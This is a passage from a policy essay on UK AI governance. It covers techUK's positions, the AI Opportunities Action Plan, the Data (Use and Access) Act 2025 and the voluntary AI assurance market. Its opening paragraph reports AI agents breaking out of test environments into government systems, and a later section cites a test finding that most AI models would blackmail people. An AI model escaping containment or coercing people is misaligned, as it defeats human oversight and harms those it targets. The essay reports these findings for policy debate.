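Part of the paper's case for caution about regulation is now outdated, though. In 2024 it said that frontier systems posed only limited risks to cyber security and national security, so strict regulation was not yet justified. By November 2026 the committee was describing AI agents that had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

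A company that must satisfy American, European and British rules would prefer them to match, and the paper also urged the UK to stay consistent with the other two as far as it could. Daley's 2024 article similarly called for the UK to work "hand in hand with international partners" and promote international standards. Alignment is a good reason to design a UK law carefully, but a weaker reason not to have one.

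The fear of losing companies' goodwill seems to influence ministers most. The familiar argument is that regulation drives investment away, a risk that techUK's own Neil Ross had played down in 2023. Reynolds worries instead about losing access to the models. That would harm the government, which already uses frontier AI to defend its systems. Two pilots have helped it find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities.

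Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The foreword to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) called Britain the world's third largest AI market, which gives it some bargaining power. No one knows whether a developer would give up that market to avoid a safety test, because the UK has never made one compulsory.

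### How voluntary testing has worked

The record since 2025 offers some support for both sides. Companies sometimes publish unflattering results without being legally required to. Olney cited Anthropic's finding that most AI models, including its own, would blackmail people in a test. The AI Security Institute also has access to powerful systems. In October 2026 the government said that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government. Constantin reported that two OpenAI tools had broken the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours.

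Voluntary testing has therefore worked well as a source of information. There is much less reason to think it would keep a company from releasing a model against the institute's advice, since the institute is not a regulator.

The access also looks fragile. Officials fear that creating a new regulator could end the institute's early access to American models, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cited. Reynolds can treat this as a reason not to legislate, but the UK can't count on having access when it matters most if companies might withdraw it over a policy they dislike, which is the committee's argument for a legal power.

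The Tony Blair Institute's paper suggested a compromise. The government's AI institute would remain a technical adviser, because companies would trust it less if it could punish them, and a separate body might eventually enforce the rules. This might not reassure the officials, who worry about the creation of a regulator, even one separate from the institute.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

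While the promised law stalled, the government moved quickly on building and using AI. In January 2025 it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations by Matt Clifford, whom it appointed as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI opportunities. The government accepted most of the plan, which included a 20-fold increase in public computing capacity by 2030, AI Growth Zones to attract data centres and other AI infrastructure, and a National Data Library.

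techUK's *The UK's AI moment* strongly welcomed the plan but listed several omissions. The government had not committed to an exascale computer, a machine capable of a billion billion calculations a second, or planned for the supply of computer chips. Its timetable for computing power and its intentions on visas were also unclear. David wanted more detail within six months.

Clifford also proposed that regulators get more money for AI expertise and report every year on how they had enabled innovation. He suggested creating a central body with statutory powers and a higher tolerance for risk if they did not do enough. The government agreed to the new body only in principle. techUK welcomed the regulatory measures as a group, so its view of that body alone is unclear. The body would be meant to make regulators bolder about AI and would not restrain the companies developing frontier models.

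Daley (2025) gave her own fuller response later in the year in *From plan to action*. She welcomed the long-term plan for computing infrastructure, with its 10-year investment commitment, and asked the government to involve industry from the outset. She also wanted researchers to have easier access to the country's existing computers. She argued that Growth Zones would last only if they became home to a cluster of businesses, which meant planning for local people's skills as well as for buildings.

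Daley wrote that promising AI projects too often get stuck at the pilot stage. She wanted strong government leadership and incentives to spread AI through every department. The plan also proposed AI Champions, people who would promote the technology in particular industries. Daley thought they could help, but only if their work matched what businesses needed.

Her requests on skills were the most specific. She asked for a new version of the Skills Toolkit, a 2020 government guide to online courses, with more advanced courses leading to qualifications. She wanted employers to have more choice over the training they could fund through the Growth and Skills Levy. She also wanted independent bodies to accredit the courses, so that employers and learners could tell whether they were worth the money. Daley acknowledged that some techUK members provide such courses. Those members could benefit from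 a new Toolkit.

The article does not mention regulation or techUK's earlier complaints about exascale computing, chips and visas. It reads more as an offer to help with the plan than as an assessment of it.

The government published a progress report on 29 January 2026, counting 38 of the 50 commitments as met. techUK's *Delivery must now be the focus of the UK’s AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) called this an important foundation but said the test should be whether people were using AI across the economy and public services. Much of the work with the most direct effect was still under way, including expanding pilots nationally, helping small firms and "resolving regulatory uncertainty". At techUK's conference on the plan that month, Narayan said only 18% of UK businesses used AI (techUK, 2026). A panel there on forthcoming legislation argued that clear, well-resourced regulation could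 speed up adoption.

The plan did not address the case for a frontier AI law, because building data centres and training workers does not settle whether a company should be free to release a model that the AI Security Institute considers dangerous. As the plan leads hospitals, councils and companies to depend on frontier models, losing access to them would do more damage, which supports Reynolds's argument. A failure in one of those models would also do more damage, which strengthens the case for a law. The committee also argued that people will not adopt AI they do not trust, so proper safeguards would help the government reach its own goal.

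The plan is also in some tension with Narayan's claim that Britain lacks the infrastructure to build superintelligence, because the government is trying to expand that infrastructure as fast as it can. The promised capacity may still be far short of what the largest American developers use.

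## Data law, digital ethics and AI assurance

Without an AI statute, people need another reason to trust the technology. Daley starts with data protection law, which already gives people rights over information about them. She sees digital ethics as a way to find problems that the law misses, and AI assurance as a way to show that a system works as it should.

### From data skills to data rights

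Daley spoke mostly about skills when she gave evidence to the Science and Technology Committee on 28 October 2015, although a data breach at the telecoms company TalkTalk was in the news. She said that 62% of techUK's members expected a significant gap in big data skills over the next five years, and that big data could create 56,000 jobs. The chair, Nicola Blackwood, had just quoted techUK's written evidence that a lack of digital skills affected 93% of companies and cost the economy about £2 billion a year. Daley asked for better computing lessons, training for people already in work, and changes to skilled-worker visas to fill jobs in the meantime.

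She also wanted "a culture of data confidence" in companies and schools. She seems to have meant both being able to use data well and being comfortable with how others use it. To make people more comfortable, she proposed to "rebalance" the public debate by talking more about the good uses of data.

Her only direct comment on data protection was that some big data, such as weather data, isn't personal. That is true, but it doesn't address people's worries about personal data. Blackwood cited a review in which trust in government and banks to hold data was about 40%, and trust in other companies was under 5%. Chirdeep Chhabra of the Digital Catapult, the innovation centre behind the review, blamed a lack of transparency, because retailers collect a lot of personal data without telling customers what they do with it. The MP Stella Creasy asked whether people needed a legal right to pass their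 data from one company to another. Chhabra said he had not yet seen that happen in any country without legislation.

By 2019 Daley was putting much more weight on rights. When Richard Sharpe of Archives of IT asked her who should own the data about him, she told him it was "the wrong question". She said nobody can own data the way they own an umbrella or a bicycle. She uses her own name, for example, but doesn't own it, and there are other Sue Daleys. She argued that people need a say over when others use data about them, and the ability to take it back or have it deleted. The distinction is sound, because someone who owned their data could sell it and lose all control over it, while a right to have it deleted can stay with them whatever company holds it.

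Daley praised the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had applied for a year, as "a great step forward" in providing such rights, citing the right to be forgotten and the duty to notify people of data breaches. Sharpe asked whether, if an interviewer had made up quotes and had the record erased under the right to be forgotten, the next person he interviewed shouldn't know. Daley said that such cases had to be judged one by one, and that Sharpe was really asking whether it was fair or ethical, which the law might not settle.

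GDPR mattered for trade as well. After Brexit, personal data could keep flowing freely from the EU only if the EU granted the UK data adequacy, a decision that British law protects the data well enough. Daley called this "really really important" and asked what would happen to a driverless car that came off a ferry in France if nobody there could process its data. Adequacy gives the industry a strong reason to want British data law to stay close to the EU's, even when companies would like lighter rules.

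### The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

The UK kept GDPR in its own law after Brexit, and the Conservative government then tried to loosen it through the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill. techUK called the bill's changes "measured and balanced". The bill ran out of time before the 2024 election, but Labour revived many of its provisions in a new bill, which became the Data (Use and Access) Act on 19 June 2025. In *Data (Use and Access) Bill 2025 becomes law*, Linkomies judged the Act less dramatic than the Conservative plan.

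The Act's biggest change for AI concerns decisions that software makes alone. Under the old rule, an organisation could not leave a decision with legal or similarly significant effects entirely to software unless a contract required it, the law authorised it or the person explicitly consented. The Act allows these decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* told businesses that the change opened "new strategic opportunities" to use AI.

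techUK supported it. According to techUK's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Passes*, organisations would be able to automate more low-risk decisions, such as personalising a service or speeding up logins. But the old ban only covered decisions with significant effects, so most of these uses were probably legal already. The Act makes more difference to decisions about mortgages and jobs, where techUK's emphasis is on the safeguards. In an earlier briefing techUK accepted that AI could amplify existing inequalities and called human review of significant decisions essential.

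Critics thought the safeguards were too weak. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Policy briefing* (2025), written while the bill was before MPs, argued that companies had previously had to show why they could automate a decision, but under the bill the people affected would have to enforce their own rights. It argued that they would struggle to do this because they could find out how the system worked in general but not why it had decided against them. The institute wanted a right to a personal explanation, a one-month deadline for replies, and reviewers with the competence and authority to change a decision. techUK's summary of the final law does not mention a right to a personal explanation.

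Others objected more bluntly. Open Rights Group's *Data Use and Access Bill will fail to protect public* said the bill "weakens our rights" when strong data law was an essential defence against harmful AI. Summers (2025), in *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform*, warned that the bill would weaken an already imperfect limit on which government decisions could be fully automated.

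In the hiring example, the retailer no longer needs the applicant's consent or another exception to let its software reject her with no human involved. It does have to tell her, which removes one obstacle to a discrimination claim. But these rules do not apply if a recruiter is meaningfully involved, and the bill gave ministers the power to decide what counts as meaningful. The institute cited research by Sele and Chugunova, who found that human review made people more willing to accept automated decisions but generally made the decisions less accurate.

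The reform also broadened the definition of scientific research, for which organisations can reuse personal data more freely. The institute feared that companies would use the broader definition to train commercial AI products on data scraped from the internet or social media. It pointed out that ministers had first prepared the provisions before ChatGPT appeared, when companies had less to gain from collecting data on that scale.

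Smart Data schemes are closer to what Daley asked for in 2019. They are meant to make it easier to share data safely in fields such as finance, energy and home buying. For example, a customer could let a rival supplier see their energy use. This is roughly the right that Creasy raised in 2015, and it did require legislation. Despite her seat on the government's Smart Data Council, Daley is not known to have commented on the Act herself. Antony Walker welcomed it on behalf of techUK.

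### Adequacy and copyright

Some lawyers worried that looser rules would lead the UK to lose its adequacy decision, and the Law Society was still concerned about this when the Act passed, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *The Law Society welcomes Data Act but raises concerns*. techUK had earlier dismissed the same fear as a misconception, apparently when discussing the Conservative bill. It also said most of its members did not expect looser record-keeping and accountability rules to change how they managed data, because they had to satisfy several countries' laws anyway. If so, those rules would have saved international companies very little, and would mainly have benefited firms that operate only in Britain.

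So far techUK has been right about adequacy. In December 2025 the European Commission renewed its decision until December 2031, though it can still withdraw it if British law moves too far from the EU's.

The most heated argument over the Act was about copyright. Developers train AI models on huge amounts of text, images and music, often without the owners' permission. The House of Lords wanted to make developers disclose what they had used, and artists including Elton John and Dua Lipa campaigned for protection. The Commons rejected the disclosure requirement (Clyde & Co, *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, 2025). Peers let the bill through on the basis that the government would report on its copyright plans, including how to enforce the rules and what to do about models trained abroad (Thiara, *UK Data Bill becomes law as it receives Royal Assent Today*, 2025).

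The courts have not settled the matter either. Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training, for lack of evidence that the training had happened in Britain, before the High Court ruled in November 2025. In autumn 2026 Narayan claimed that copyright law prevents anyone from building a frontier model in the UK, which suggests that the government had not created a broad exception for AI training by then. Daley has no known public position on the dispute.

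### Where the law runs out

Daley was calling for ethics bodies before most people had heard of generative AI. When the government backed a Council of Data Ethics within the Alan Turing Institute in April 2016, she welcomed it in a comment published by techUK, describing it as an independent body to consider the "legal, social and ethical issues" that big data raised. Two years later, in another comment for techUK, she wanted the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, "up and running as soon as possible", and asked for more money for the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law.

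techUK held its first Digital Ethics Summit in 2017. Sharpe credited Daley with initiating it, and she explained that several separate conversations had been going on about the social effects of data and AI. techUK's role was to bring companies, academics, officials and campaigners together to work out what digital ethics meant. Her own questions were practical ones. Who is accountable for an automated decision? Can the person affected understand it and challenge it? By the second summit, in 2018, the discussion had moved on to what difference any of this made to people's lives.

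Sharpe suggested that digital ethics might be an oxymoron, like journalism ethics. He said that there would always be "naughty boys" such as Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data, and that surely laws were needed to deal with them. Daley agreed that law was the foundation, but said that organisations also had to work out how to apply it, and that laws had to keep up with technology. She said that ethics gave people a way to ask whether the law left gaps, and that it was "never going to be a tick box exercise".

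This is a better answer than claiming that ethics can restrain a company determined to misuse data. It also commits her to more than she may have intended, because finding a gap does little good unless someone fills it, and sometimes only Parliament can do that.

Companion chatbots are a good example of the sequence Daley described in 2019, in which a gap is identified first and the law follows. On 3 December 2025, she was on a panel about putting digital ethics into practice at the ninth Digital Ethics Summit. According to techUK's *Unpacking the Digital Ethics Summit 2025* (2025), panellists at the summit said that AI companions lacked adequate legal coverage despite serious psychological risks. By February 2026 the government had sought powers to bring some chatbots under online safety law, though nothing shows that the summit prompted this.

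The same panel cautioned against rushing to legislate before people fully understood the technology. It also wanted more transparency about data, six months after the Commons had refused to make developers disclose their training data. In its account, techUK does not say which panellist made which point, so neither view is necessarily Daley's.

Walker told the 2025 summit that the language had shifted "from ethics to assurance". The government had already renamed the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in 2024. techUK's *Digital Ethics Summit 2026*, the programme for the tenth summit on 2 December, acknowledged that the end of some bodies and initiatives may have left gaps. It also listed the Ada Lovelace Institute among the institutions techUK had called for, though the institute has since become one of the most persistent critics of the approach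 techUK supports.

### How assurance works

The standards body BSI sells a service that examines an AI system's algorithms, models and datasets to check whether the system performs as intended. The service follows published technical standards, including one for measuring bias, so that another auditor could repeat the tests. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses the service as an example and sets out the information that auditors need.

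Suppose the supplier of the CV-scoring tool hired an auditor of this kind. The work might go as follows:

1. The supplier states what the tool is for and where its limits are, for example that it ranks applicants for shop jobs in the UK.
2. It gives the auditor access to the training data and to a sample of the scores. A thorough audit would also cover the model's inner workings, while a cheap one might rely on documents alone.
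3. The auditor compares the scores of equally qualified men and women, using a recognised measure of bias.
4. The auditor checks who monitors the tool after a sale and how the supplier tests changes to it.
5. The supplier receives a report that it can show to employers.

techUK has worked on assurance for several years. The government's portfolio of AI assurance techniques, a collection of real examples launched in 2023, was developed in collaboration with the association, as techUK reported on the day of the white paper. A later paper, techUK's *Ethics in Action*, matched methods of assurance to the white paper's five principles. Daley introduced it by saying that organisations had to bridge the gap between ethical principles and everyday practice. The principles have no legal force of their own, so in her version of the UK approach assurance does much of the work of turning them into something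 a company can be checked against.

The roadmap, published on 3 September 2025, identified several weaknesses in the AI assurance market. The quality of assurance services was unclear, and none of the existing certificates in AI assurance were issued by an organisation accredited by the national accreditation service. The government cited a study suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools might use measures that could cause harm. Auditors also struggled to get information, including training data, from the companies they were auditing.

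Ministers considered certifying assurance methods or accrediting firms, but thought the market too immature for either to work fully, so they decided to start with the people who do the work. A consortium would write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills auditors need and work out what information they should be able to see. A fund of £11 million, slightly more than the £10 million the government had given regulators the year before, would pay for new methods of testing highly capable systems.

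Daley welcomed the plan in techUK's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation Launches Trusted third-party AI Assurance roadmap*. She called assurance "key to building trust" and wanted the market to be "inclusive" and "commercially viable". The consortium launched in June 2026 under BCS, the professional body for IT, with techUK leading its industry advisory group. By the roadmap's first anniversary, according to techUK's *One year on*, members were still working on the code, the skills framework and the guidance on information. The National Physical Laboratory was leading a new Centre for AI Measurement.

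### Force and customers

Companies don't have to buy assurance, and voluntary codes carry no penalties. Daley could reply that she never offered ethics or assurance as a replacement for law. Discrimination and misuse of personal data are illegal whether or not a company signs a code, and assurance helps honest companies find problems before a regulator or customer does. That is reasonable, but it depends on assurance having enough customers.

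techUK says there are. In techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), it reported that investors were asking for evidence of assurance, insurers were taking it into account and buyers were starting to write AI governance into contracts. The government put the market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and said it could reach £18.8 billion by 2035. An earlier official report had forecast £6.5 billion for the same year, according to Pinsent Masons. A forecast that nearly triples so quickly is a weak basis for policy, and the higher figure assumes that the barriers to adopting AI come down.

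Independent research is less encouraging. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* found that demand for external assurance "does not reflect its value". Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, found limits on both supply and demand. BCS's *What is AI assurance* said many buyers did not fully understand what they would be paying for. It also found that adoption was faster in sectors with existing technical skills and a habit of outside audit, and that assurance fits most easily where regulation already requires rigorous testing.

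That last finding matters most for Daley's case because it suggests that assurance grows out of regulation and is a poor substitute for it. In July 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute took the similar view that laws such as the EU's AI Act had created some of the existing demand for assurance, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*. If governments relied on market incentives instead, the industry would need shared definitions and practices, which the consortium is only now starting to write.

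Trust also depends on who does the checking. In focus groups with 35 members of the public, described by BCS, people distrusted checks done only by profit-seeking developers. techUK's advisory group is meant to represent companies that build, buy and use AI, so it will help shape the standards by which auditors judge some of its own members. The companies' knowledge is useful, and BCS chairs the consortium, but a code for auditors that looked like the industry's own work would not reassure the focus group participants. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, argued that the public wanted binding rules and that AI should be "safe before sale".

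Horton (2026), in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*, reported the institute's finding that the government lacked ways to measure whether oversight of AI in public services was effective. techUK has also been fairly open about weaknesses in AI assurance. It wrote in June 2026 that the appetite for assurance existed but "the profession to deliver it credibly does not yet", and its 2026 summit programme included the question of whether assurance was the answer to building trust.

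For now, the supplier of the CV-scoring tool can choose not to have it audited. If an audit finds that the tool marks women down, the voluntary code does not require the supplier to publish the report or withdraw the product. An employer who knew to ask for the report could buy a different tool, and techUK is counting on this kind of pressure.
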